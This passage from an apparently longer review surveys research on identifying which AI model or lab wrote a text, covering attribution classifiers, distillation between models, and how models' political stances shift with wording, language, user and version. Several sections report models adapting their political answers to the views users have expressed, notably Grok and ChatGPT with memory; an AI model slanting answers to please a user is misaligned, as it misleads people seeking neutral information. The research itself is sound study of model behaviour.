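Paraphrasing and translation replace much of this vocabulary, yet accuracy stayed above 91%. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning matters more than exact word choice. That may be right, but meaning here covers much more than opinion. A translated answer keeps roughly the same length, level of detail and order of points as the original. Summaries lose most of that, and accuracy fell to 58.1%, still almost three times the rate for guessing. Summaries still reflect the model's choice of examples and points, and any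 side it took. The experiment can't separate the effects of these, and most of the prompts had nothing to do with politics.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, removed more of the text's surface features. They tested one model from each of eight families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a simpler classifier that combined layout, grammar, vocabulary and meaning. It identified the source of 81% of the raw answers. They then had another model paraphrase each answer, and they cut words from both ends and removed formatting, capital letters and punctuation. Accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Accuracy was 42% when the classifier used only embeddings, the features closest to meaning.

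The kind of task made an even larger difference. On one set of prompts, the classifier identified 95% of the raw answers that argued a case or gave advice, but only 36% of those that rewrote a text the user had supplied. A rewriting task fixes most of the content, so the models have less room to differ. When they argue or advise, models can take different stances, but they can also vary their layout and vocabulary. The classifier used all of these, so the 95% doesn't show how well opinions alone would identify a model.

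### Naming the lab without a list of candidates

Unlike a trained classifier, the newest chat models don't need a list of candidates or thousands of sample texts to identify a text's author, according to Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. In the part of the study on AI writing, 34 models from 11 labs wrote stories, news articles and op-eds from the same 75 briefs. Five models, some of which were also among the writers, then acted as detectors. Each read one text at a time, without web access, and named the developer and model that had probably produced it.

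| Detector | Right lab, texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right lab, texts by the eight other labs | Right model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Most labs have one main model family, so identifying the lab behind a text usually identifies the family too. The top three detectors do this almost perfectly for the three largest American labs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.8%, but that overstates its ability to tell labs apart, because it answered "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" for most texts regardless of which model wrote them.

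The high figures in the first column are also easy to misread. They give the chance that a detector attributes a Claude text to Claude, but a reader with an unknown text needs the chance that a text the detector attributes to Claude is in fact Claude's. This second figure can be much lower, because the detectors often attributed texts from smaller labs to Anthropic or OpenAI. A teacher or editor relying on a detector could easily blame the wrong company's model.

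Detectors usually identified the lab whose model wrote a text, but not the exact model. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by the three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. It tended to name an older model from the same lab instead. Desai and colleagues suggest that detectors do best with models whose writing was common in the detectors' training data, which would also help explain the poor results for smaller labs.

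The detectors had to explain their choices, and their explanations were mostly about style. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, and Gemini with clichés and invented names. They also cited punctuation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes and GPT's omission of the comma before "and" in a list. Some cues relate more closely to how a model handles disagreement. Opus 5.5 described Claude's news articles as balanced and non-partisan, and its op-eds as granting an opposing point before countering it. Such a habit could be part of an opinion signature, although it does not show which side the op-ed takes. The explanations may also omit features that influenced the detectors' choices.

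### Texts from versions the classifier has never seen

A classifier trained on today's models will soon have to identify text from their successors. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution works on newer versions. They used four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama, training on the oldest version in each family and testing on the other three.

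The ATLAS method adapts one language model in five ways, each trained to predict one family's writing, rather than learning directly which features separate the families. Given a new text, it compares the probabilities the adaptations assign to each token. It limits how much any single token can count, so that one unusual word can't decide the result.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Method of Sun and colleagues |
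|---|---|---|
| Known versions, familiar kinds of text | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New versions, familiar kinds of text | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New versions, new kinds of text | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so a family keeps much of its style in later versions. Still, when only the version changed, ATLAS was wrong about roughly one in six texts. Its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points when only the kind of text changed, from news and reviews to patents and technical questions. The advantage over the older method also shows that part of the drop on new versions comes from the classifier. A classifier can learn a detail that happens to separate this year's models, such as a common opening phrase, and fail when the developer removes it through training.

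### When one model learns from another

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the clearest case of misattribution. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of its texts to Claude. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed to Moonshot 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, the two releases before K3.

Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, could explain this, since the new model can pick up the old one's style along with its abilities. Desai and colleagues point out that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude. Anthropic later accused Zhipu of the same, and the detectors also misidentified Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as Claude.

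A simpler explanation is that a detector names a famous lab when it does not recognise a text. Desai and colleagues checked this by looking at the reasons the detectors gave. The explanation fits most of the texts by open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that the detectors attributed to Claude, because they cited few of the traits that set Claude apart. For Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, the detectors cited the same dry wit as in Claude's texts, and some also noted Claude's spaced dashes or its habit of returning to the opening at the end. The detectors found these traits far less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. This makes distillation a good explanation for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, though a resemblance in style can't prove what a developer did.

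Experiments confirm that training a model on another model's answers can transfer the other model's style. Sun and colleagues trained base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above guessing. They also trained two copies of a Qwen base model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, style depended more on the training answers than on the base model.

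ATLAS can also work as a test for distillation. Ko and colleagues applied it to six models whose teachers are public knowledge, and it identified the right teacher for all six, attributing between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to that teacher. But the only options were GPT, Claude and Gemini. With the same options, it attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, although Fable 5.2 could usually identify K2.6 as Moonshot's. Both results can be correct, because K2.6 may resemble Claude more than it resembles GPT or Gemini and still have a recognisable style of its own. Modarres and colleagues likewise separated three distilled models from their teachers, with accuracies from 75% to almost 100%. They also cite research that separated models differing only in details such as the order of their training data, so a distinct fingerprint does not require a distinct editorial choice.

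A resemblance to GPT is especially weak evidence of which model wrote a text, because many models share it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok-2 out of the training data, their classifier labeled 82.8% of Grok-2's answers as ChatGPT's. It also tended to label Claude's and Gemini's answers as ChatGPT's when those models were left out.

Grok shows that two model families can write in a similar style but express different opinions. Desai and colleagues' detectors attributed most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, and Elon Musk has testified that his company partly distilled OpenAI's models. Yet when Convovo forced Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to recommend candidates in the US midterms, they mostly chose opposite parties, so a reader who went by politics instead of style would have guessed Grok. Neither high accuracy in attribution nor a shared style is therefore evidence of whether families agree.

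### What models write about when nobody sets a topic

A model's choice of subject is closer to opinion than its punctuation is, much as a publication's coverage shows its priorities. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight models from four families openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." They also left out the hidden formatting that normally marks a text as a conversation, because models that see it tend to ask what the user wants instead of continuing the text.

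The 256,000 texts the models produced differed clearly by family. More than half of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight line, was about programming or mathematics. Llama wrote more literature and psychology, and Qwen produced many multiple-choice exam questions. Religion made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's texts and less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's.

A classifier given embeddings of these texts identified the right family 80.4% of the time and the exact model 49.6% of the time. Most mistakes were between models that differed only in size. Embeddings capture wording and format as well as topic, so the 80.4% doesn't measure topic choice alone. The preferences may also reflect training data more than priorities. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen produces exam questions because it was trained on such material.

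### How much an opinion gives away

None of these studies trained a classifier on stances alone. To do so, a researcher would replace each answer with a label, such as for, against, balanced or refused, and test whether a classifier could identify the model from the pattern of labels.

*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Žatuchin, 2026) comes closest to testing whether opinions can identify a model. It studies shopping and company recommendations, which are a kind of opinion, and the brands a model names could plausibly identify it. Using the first 800 characters of an answer, a classifier could tell which of five AI services had written it 97.8% of the time. Accuracy was still 97.7% after Žatuchin masked the brand names and all other capitalised words, and formatting statistics alone gave 95.8%. The classifier evidently didn't need the recommendations, though they might still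 be useful by themselves.

Žatuchin then combined many answers into profiles, with measures such as how many brands a service named and how positive it sounded. A classifier using these profiles identified which of four services had written the answers 66.5% of the time. When it was trained on questions about which companies lead their industries and tested on gift ideas, it assigned all 22 gift profiles to the wrong service. This was a small test, with only ten training profiles, but it shows that a profile built from a model's views on one subject may not identify the model on another.

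Without a stance classifier, we can still calculate how much a single answer reveals. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often two models give that answer:

likelihood ratio = probability of the answer from model A / probability of the answer from model B

Multiplying this ratio by the odds before seeing the answer gives the odds afterwards. In the midterm test, when the models chose a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 952 times out of 1,038 (92%) and GPT did so 29 times out of 1,111 (3%), by 林's counts. A Republican pick therefore favours Grok over GPT by about 35 to 1, using the unrounded rates.

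A Republican pick makes the odds of Grok over GPT 31 times higher, but the final odds also depend on what the reader believed beforehand. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that GPT is ten times as likely as Grok to have written an answer, perhaps because more people use it. The odds for Grok start at 1 to 10, and a Republican pick raises them to 31 to 10, a probability of about 76%.

Other answers are much less informative. The table uses the midterm test and the Swiss referendum proposals on which Barmettler had models vote.

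| Answer | Grok | GPT | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the Republican | 92% | 3% | Grok, 31 to 1 |
| Picks the Democrat | 8% | 97% | GPT, 12 to 1 |
| Refuses to pick a candidate | 26% | 22% | Grok, 1.2 to 1 |
| Votes yes on a referendum proposal | 6% | 48% | GPT, 8 to 1 |
| Votes no on a referendum proposal | 94% | 52% | Grok, 1.8 to 1 |

On a question where two families agree, the ratio is close to 1 to 1, and the answer is almost no help in telling them apart. Such questions are common. Most families gave similar answers to the Swiss Smartvote questionnaire, for example. But Bot Mutiny reports that Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than 10% of the races in the midterm test. Models can give the same answer even when the question doesn't favor any particular one. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to pick any word, and 41% of the answers were "serendipity".

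Weak evidence from many answers can add up. If one family supports a typical proposal 60% of the time and another 40%, each yes favours the first family by 1.5 to 1, and each no favours the second by the same amount. Ten answers from the first family would contain about six yeses and four noes. The net two yeses would favour that family by 2.25 to 1. It would take about 42 questions to provide as much evidence as a single Republican pick.

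That calculation assumes the answers are independent, which is often false. Multiplying the odds for two Republican picks in different races would give 961 to 1, but both picks may depend on the same hidden condition, such as whether the model can search the web. In the midterm test, when the two models could search, a refusal barely helped tell them apart. Without search and with the candidates' names supplied, Grok refused far more often than GPT, so three refusals in a race favoured Grok by about 10 to 1.

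The amount of information in the prompt also affects how well a vote identifies the model. Grok's share of yes votes in the Swiss test rose from 6% to 25% when it read the full official text instead of a summary. If GPT's share stayed at 48%, a yes vote would then favour GPT over Grok by only about 2 to 1. A text's stance is also weak evidence of which model wrote it if the user asked for that stance, since Bruinsma and colleagues found that all six models in their Swedish study generally wrote what the user asked for.

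A likelihood ratio also covers only the models in the comparison. Convovo tested two, so a Republican pick could just as well have come from a third, untested model. The Swedish results suggest that a stance classifier with more candidates could probably pick out GPT and Grok but would often confuse Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral, whose positions were similar. A classifier that reads the whole text can tell at least some of those four apart. Sun and colleagues' version distinguished Claude from Gemini 99.6% of the time.

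## Whether positions survive a change of wording, language or user

People rarely ask a question exactly as a researcher did, so a signature is only useful if it survives other ways of asking. A signature depends on the gap between families, so it survives a new prompt that makes every family more conservative by the same amount. It can become unreliable when the same prompt moves two families by different amounts or in opposite directions.

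### Wording

Studies seem to disagree about how much wording matters. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models the Political Compass and two similar tests, SapplyValues and 8 Values. Barmettler reports that in this study, the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance in scores and phrasing explained under 2%. But Kamal and colleagues found that phrasing can change compass scores significantly, while text-generation settings barely do. *Navigating the digital spectrum* tested Gemma and Qwen models with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. Nearly every feature had a statistically detectable effect in the four largest models.

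Both results can be true, because a real effect can account for a small share of the variance. Suppose the models' average scores typically lie 2 points from the overall mean, and a new wording typically moves a score by a quarter of a point. The variances are then 4 and 0.0625, so wording accounts for about 1.5% of the total, though a study with hundreds of prompts would still detect its effect.

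This kind of analysis also normally attributes to wording only the shift that all the models share. If a new wording moved Claude one point to the left and GPT one point to the right, the average effect would be zero, but the gap between them would change by two points. That change would be part of the variance that neither the model nor the wording explains. In the study by Sakhawat and colleagues, this remainder is less than 10%, which is small but matters for families that were already close together.

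The shares of variance also depend on what the researchers vary. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) put political personas in the system prompt, and according to Timoneda, the persona, not the model, then determined the answer. A study that mixed such prompts with ordinary rewordings would attribute far less than 90% of the variance to the model. The shares are also for individual models, so even a share of 90% does not show that models from the same family resemble one another.

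Total scores can also hide changes in individual answers, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. A user who asks about one of the affected subjects still gets the opposite answer.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* reports how nine models answered questions about 24 disputes, mostly outside American politics, with each question worded in three ways. In 42 of the 216 combinations of model and dispute (19%), at least one of the three answers opposed another. Mistral 7B accounts for 11 of these, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 for one each. Some of the reversals are probably due to chance, because each model answered each wording only once, at a temperature that encourages variety. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were also the only pair of models to take the same side in all 24 disputes.

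Mistral 7B is small, but size alone does not explain inconsistency. *Whose Side Are You On?* asked models in five ways whether they supported posts by politicians from 23 countries, for example whether they agreed with a post or found it compatible with their views. The table shows how often the answers matched.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.4% (1 billion parameters) | 36.9% (3 billion) | 62.0% (8 billion) |
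| DeepSeek (distilled models) | 22.6% (1.5 billion) | 40.5% (7 billion) | 46.5% (14 billion) |
| Gemma 3 | 48.4% (1 billion) | 64.2% (4 billion) | 49.9% (12 billion) |
| Qwen 2.5 | 54.8% (3 billion) | 70.8% (7 billion) | 54.5% (14 billion) |

Only DeepSeek improved steadily with size. All these models are small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for the leading ones.

Post-training did not reliably make answers more consistent either. Agreement across wordings rose from 56.9% in the base version of Llama to 61.7% in the instruction-tuned version, but fell from 60.8% to 49.5% for Gemma. Gemma's drop came from neutral answers, which rose from 3.1% to 22.1%. Without neutral and unsure answers, Gemma's agreement was almost the same before and after post-training (67.8% and 68.2%), and Qwen's rose from 63.0% to 70.3%. So post-training made these models more likely to take a side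 under one wording and stay neutral under another, but not more likely to switch sides.

But a high rate of agreement does not prove that a model has a position, because a model that supports everything will look perfectly consistent. DictaLM, an Israeli model in the same study, never opposed a post from any political group in the five countries with published results.

### Language

Barmettler put the 48 Swiss referendum proposals to the models in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's own texts in each language. Qwen, DeepSeek and Cohere's Command A gave the same answer in all four languages on 77% to 83% of the proposals. The table shows the results for five other models.

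| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes votes in German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

In German, Grok and Mistral both looked averse to change. Grok rarely voted yes in any language, so its aversion survives translation. Mistral's did not hold in Romansh, where it voted yes on 82% of the questions it answered. It refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so that figure rests on only about 28 answers, but even if every refusal counted as a no, its yes rate would be about 48%.

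Grok's consistency score somewhat overstates how stable its positions are, because a model that nearly always votes no will often give four matching answers by chance. At Grok's yes rates, four unrelated votes would all match about 61% of the time, compared with 13% at GPT's. Grok's 83.3% is therefore much weaker evidence of stable positions than GPT's 97.9%.

GPT-5.4 may have answered consistently across languages because it had memorized the referendum results. Barmettler correctly argues that memorization can't explain the inconsistency of Mistral and Llama, but that doesn't rule it out for GPT. The title and date of each vote also stayed in German throughout, which may have made the answers more alike than they would be for someone writing entirely in Romansh.

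Language can matter more when the speakers of two languages are on opposite sides of a dispute. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece over the Aegean islands when the question was in Greek and with Turkey when it was in Turkish. Across seven disputes between countries with different languages, a model's stance reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. The researchers suggest that a prompt in Turkish makes the model rely more on Turkish texts, which more often support Turkey. They used machine translation for the questions and answers, so some reversals could be translation errors.

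The Swiss results do not follow this pattern. French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the models' changes between French and German did not track those differences. This is weak evidence, because with 48 votes Barmettler had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest correlation, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* reached a similar conclusion from 14 languages. Its models' compass scores varied by language, but the researchers saw no sign of a distinct political outlook in each one. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found that language affected models' answers to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, and Barmettler puts the shift from German to English at 3.5 points.

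Refusal rates also vary with language and text length. When the models read only the short summaries, Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German and 54% in Romansh. Grok seldom refused on the summaries, but with the longer booklets it refused 50–73% of the questions in French and 22–27% in German. Gemini voted more often with the longer text and Grok less often, so one test in one language is weak evidence of how often either family refuses.

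### Arguments

The study of 24 disputes also tried adding arguments and reversing the question. A short argument against the model's original stance changed that stance in 45 of the 216 cases. Arguments for both sides changed it in 37, and reversing the question changed it in 27 (for example, asking whether Russia was unjustified instead of justified). GPT-5, for instance, first answered that demands for democracy were the main driver of the Arab Spring, but answered that they were not after reading a brief counterargument.

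The models changed position most often on the Arab Spring (17 times across all models and methods), followed by Kashmir (14 times). No method changed any model's position that Palestinians are oppressed or that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified. Only Mistral changed its answer on which side is justified in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

All nine models took the same stance on each of these three stable subjects. The positions that change least when the prompt changes are therefore often ones that model families share, so they don't help tell the families apart.

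DeepSeek's answers about China are an exception. It was the only model to defend China's treatment of minorities and claims in the South China Sea, and it kept both positions under all four methods. But its stance on Xinjiang changed under two of them.

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used longer arguments written by people. They took 107 contentious American issues from the Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand arguments, and reworded the questions to be neutral. Five models answered every question without arguments, with arguments for one side only, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with equal numbers for each side. Four more models did the same for the ten issues that most divided the first five.

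The arguments could change a model's position substantially. Without any, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act 100% of the time when given only criticism of it, but 6.7% of the time when a single argument in favour was added.

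Adding arguments to the prompt, even evenly balanced ones, also ended Claude Opus 4's refusals. With an almost empty prompt, it had refused 83.3% of the questions about gun control and 74.4% of those about reparations for slavery. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers rarely has such a short prompt, so a test without search may record refusals that users of the app never see.

Openness to persuasion is harder to attribute to a model family. On the ten most disputed issues, Grok 3 had the highest open-mindedness score of all nine models and Grok 3 mini had the lowest. The score is doubtful because the paper's definition would count a complete reversal, from always for to always against, as no change, while its worked example counts it as a full change. But Grok 3 mini was also the most persistent model in the study of 24 disputes, where its stance changed on only five, compared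 with 19 for Mistral 7B. So the two sizes of Grok 3 probably do differ.

There is better evidence that model families differ in which arguments persuade them. Triedman and Shmatikov measured how models responded to each argument and found a median correlation of 0.722 between models of the same family and 0.511 between models of different families. The first figure comes from only a handful of pairs. The second would be higher without Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose responses barely correlated with those of any other model.

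### The user

Information about the user can affect a model's answers more than the wording of the question does. Timoneda's scripted users revealed their views on abortion without naming a party. On a scale from 0 (never legal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing, 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. A questionnaire that included no information about the user would have recorded only an average near 6.79.

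How a model family treats different users can vary by subject. DeepSeek refused 76% of the abortion questions, but on Catalan independence it answered most users and adapted to their views. Claude answered some strongly conservative users on abortion, but on Catalonia it refused 96% of the time, regardless of the user. GPT, Gemma and Mistral each behaved much the same on both subjects.

Answers were far more stable where the evidence or the moral verdict is settled. All six systems condemned Nazism regardless of the user. On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics almost exactly the same answers as everyone else. Gemma avoided taking a position with sceptics about half the time, but kept to the scientific consensus when it did answer. Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when it had no information about the user, and 6.78 with strong sceptics.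 Pressing Grok for a direct answer raised its score by an average of 0.85 points each time.

Grok also adapted its answers to the user when the subject changed. When the user in the abortion conversations later asked about gun control for the first time, only Grok's answers followed the views the user had expressed on abortion.

Whether models adapt more to conservatives or to liberals may depend on how users reveal their politics. When Törnberg and Schimmel stated the user's political identity in the prompt, the models adapted more to conservatives than to progressives, which would make sense if the models already answer as though anyone giving them a political questionnaire is liberal. Timoneda's users instead expressed opinions in the messages before the main question, and most systems adapted more readily to liberals, with Claude and Grok as the exceptions. The two results don't necessarily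 conflict, because Fu and colleagues, whom Timoneda cites, found that labels and opinions influence answers separately.

Scripted users state their politics just before they ask a question, but real users may have mentioned theirs months earlier, if at all. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, a Princeton team audited ChatGPT with real users from 31 October to 3 November 2026, the last days before the US midterms. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it.

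With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. If the answers are normally distributed, an answer with memory would favour the user's side more than one without it about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Some individual answers moved much further. For one Michigan Democrat whose main concern was democracy, the answer was neutral (0) without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The results are preliminary, and the comparison may understate personalization, since ChatGPT can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

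The effect is, unsurprisingly, much smaller than in Timoneda's test. Timoneda's users had just discussed abortion for several messages and then pressed for a verdict. The Princeton questions were mostly requests for information, such as where candidates stand or how tariffs have affected the country, and some participants may never have discussed politics with ChatGPT. A family's tendency to agree with its users can therefore be strong in a heated conversation but barely visible in ordinary use.

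### Gaps that survive

The difference between GPT and Grok is the most durable in these tests. On abortion, both models' answers shifted about four points in the same direction between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. Grok's answers averaged 4.05 with liberals and 0.07 with conservatives, and the gap between the two models was 4.35 points with liberals and 4.75 with conservatives. Grok refused 85% of the abortion questions, so its averages rest on few answers. In the Swiss votes, GPT's yes rate was 31 to 42 percentage points higher than Grok's in every language.

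Other gaps between models depend on the user or the language. When DeepSeek took a position on abortion, it was liberal with everyone except strong conservatives, for whom its answers averaged 0.1. A strongly conservative user could therefore easily tell it from GPT by its stance, but a liberal user hardly could. Mistral voted yes far less often than GPT in German and far more often in Romansh, so someone who had learned to recognise it by its votes in one language would misidentify it in the other.

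Refusals are the least dependable part of a signature, because another language, a longer text or a few arguments can remove them. The clearest exception is Gemma on abortion, where it refused all 900 times, whatever the user had said and however hard the user pressed.

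## Whether positions survive from one version to the next

A difference in opinions between two model families can persist across new wordings and new users and still disappear within months, because the models change. If a chatbot answers a question differently in October than it did in September, the reason may be chance, an unannounced change to the service or a new release. Companies announce new releases, but researchers usually have only the answers to help them distinguish an unannounced change from chance.

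### Thirty days of the same questions

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, using the consumer apps. The five were Gemini Flash 3.6, Mistral's Vibe in its Think mode, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each scored 40 actions of the last four US administrations, such as the Affordable Care Act and the 2025 tariffs, from −5 to +5 for their effect on the country over 50 years, and rated 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. Every run used a fresh temporary chat so that earlier conversations could not influence it.

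All five configurations ranked the administrations in the same order. Actions averaged +2.65 under Obama, +2.04 under Biden, −0.67 in Trump's first term and −2.95 in his second. Two different configurations gave an action opposite signs in only 4.3% of same-day comparisons. This agreement looks like a shared lean, and it means the configurations can be told apart only by the size of their scores.

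| Two scores for the same action | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same configuration, same day | 0.27–0.39 for Claude and Gemini, 0.55 for Mistral |
| Same configuration, 25 days apart | 0.46–0.62 for Claude and Gemini, about 1.0 for Mistral |
| Opus 5 at its two effort settings, same day | 0.38 |
| Any other two configurations, same day | 0.67–0.88 |

For Claude and Gemini, waiting 25 days changed the scores less than switching to another company's chatbot did. If anything, the scores were more stable than the table shows. Both runs on a given day listed the actions in the same order, but the order changed from one day to the next, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. Vasilyev attributes most of this increase to the new order, because one more day of news can hardly change a verdict on the 2009 stimulus. Lengthening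 the interval from one day to 25 added only another 0.06 to 0.14 points to the difference, except for Mistral.

The results give weaker support for a family signature. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are both Claude models, but their scores differed by at least 0.67 points, when no two configurations differed by more than 0.88. The Claude configurations were still closer to one another than to Gemini or Mistral, so family had some effect, but the choice of model within the family also made a large difference.

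Vasilyev used a single English prompt for each set of items, and three of the five configurations came from Anthropic. The study left out GPT and Grok, whose positions differ most clearly in other tests. Claude Opus 5 helped choose the presidential actions. The prompt also named the administration behind each action, so a model's view of a president could have affected its scores.

Models also differ in how much their answers vary by chance. When Huang repeated identical moral dilemmas two to four weeks apart, the Claude models gave the same answer 97.5–98.8% of the time. A GPT model gave the same answer 85.6% of the time, even though Huang asked it again after only days. If 10% of answers changed in a later test, that would suggest drift in the Claude models but could easily be chance in the GPT model.

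### Changes to a running service

Vasilyev found three changes to the services during the month. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its app. Most visibly, "incognito" mode became "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate Think option disappeared. Mistral's average absolute score for presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale. Its comments on those actions became almost three times as long.

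The change also made Mistral harder to recognise on presidential actions, where its average distance from the mean score of the other four configurations fell by about 40%, from 0.85 to 0.51 points. On the hypothetical reforms, that distance stayed at 0.75. Mistral does not state which model runs the new service, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a new model or new software around an old one.

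Claude Sonnet 5 changed for only six days. Vasilyev asked it daily when its training data ended, and it usually answered January 2026, but on 18–21 and 23–24 September it answered August 2026. On those six days its comments were longer, it rated the reforms as less contested, and it gave presidential actions a score of zero about twice as often (4.6% against 2.1%). On the 22nd it answered January again, and its comments and contestedness ratings returned to their usual levels. Because the stated date and the behaviour changed together, Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under the same name, although a model's account of itself is poor evidence.

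Claude Opus 5 was markedly more neutral than before at both effort settings on five of the seven days before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The share of zero scores rose from at most 2.5% to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other, and comments with words such as "uncertain" became about twice as common. Anthropic's published system prompt did not change during the experiment, and the cause is unknown.

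During this episode, the scores for all four administrations moved towards zero, so the Democratic presidents' scores fell and Trump's rose. On a left–right scale, this would look like a shift to the right, although the model had only started giving milder verdicts.

Vasilyev used permutation tests to check whether such changes were due to chance. For Sonnet, he compared the average on the six August days with the average on the 23 January days, then repeated the comparison for all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Fewer than one in 10,000 of these choices produced as large a gap in comment length. The test is fair only if the unusual days are identified without using the scores, as Sonnet's were from its answers about its training data. The five Opus days could not be identified independently of the scores, so Vasilyev compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with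 all the days from then on. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly. This is good evidence that something changed around the release, but not that the release caused it.

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) sent 12 models more than 12,000 prompts from July to November 2024, most of them almost every day. They turned the answers into embeddings and tracked how far each answer was from the model's average answer to the same prompt. The answers changed abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The October change occurred because the name "gpt-4o" had started to point to a newer version of the model, but the other two had no known explanation.

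The change on 3 September affected several GPT and Claude models. Two rival companies are unlikely to have altered their models on the same day, and the study used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a fixed date. A change in the researchers' own software seems a simpler explanation, especially since they switched to a different Perplexity model at that point, but Cen and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The change also need not mean that the models' opinions changed. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict vote shares by explaining that accurate predictions were impossible. Afterwards it still declined, but typically began with an apology.

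Other changes do affect which subjects a model will discuss. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) describe their project AI Watchman, which asks models the same questions about hundreds of topics every week. It detected a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel-related content in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 seemed to refuse more prompts about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, then returned to its usual rate within a week. A test run once or twice a year would probably miss such a brief change. Metaxa and Engler caution that this kind of data can't prove what caused a change.

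### New releases

Timoneda made the most detailed comparison of two releases, Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Both sets of conversations used the same scripted users and questions about abortion, and a single AI grader scored them from 0 (never legal) to 10 (always legal).

| Average answer on abortion | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal users | 9.2 | 3.9–4.7, depending on the turn |
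| Moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Strongly conservative users | 0 (two answers) | 0.8 |
| All users, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The bottom row barely changes because the many refusals, each counted as 5, hide the change in Grok's answers to liberals. Its answers to conservatives did not become more conservative and may have moved towards the centre, although Grok 3 gave too few of them to be sure.

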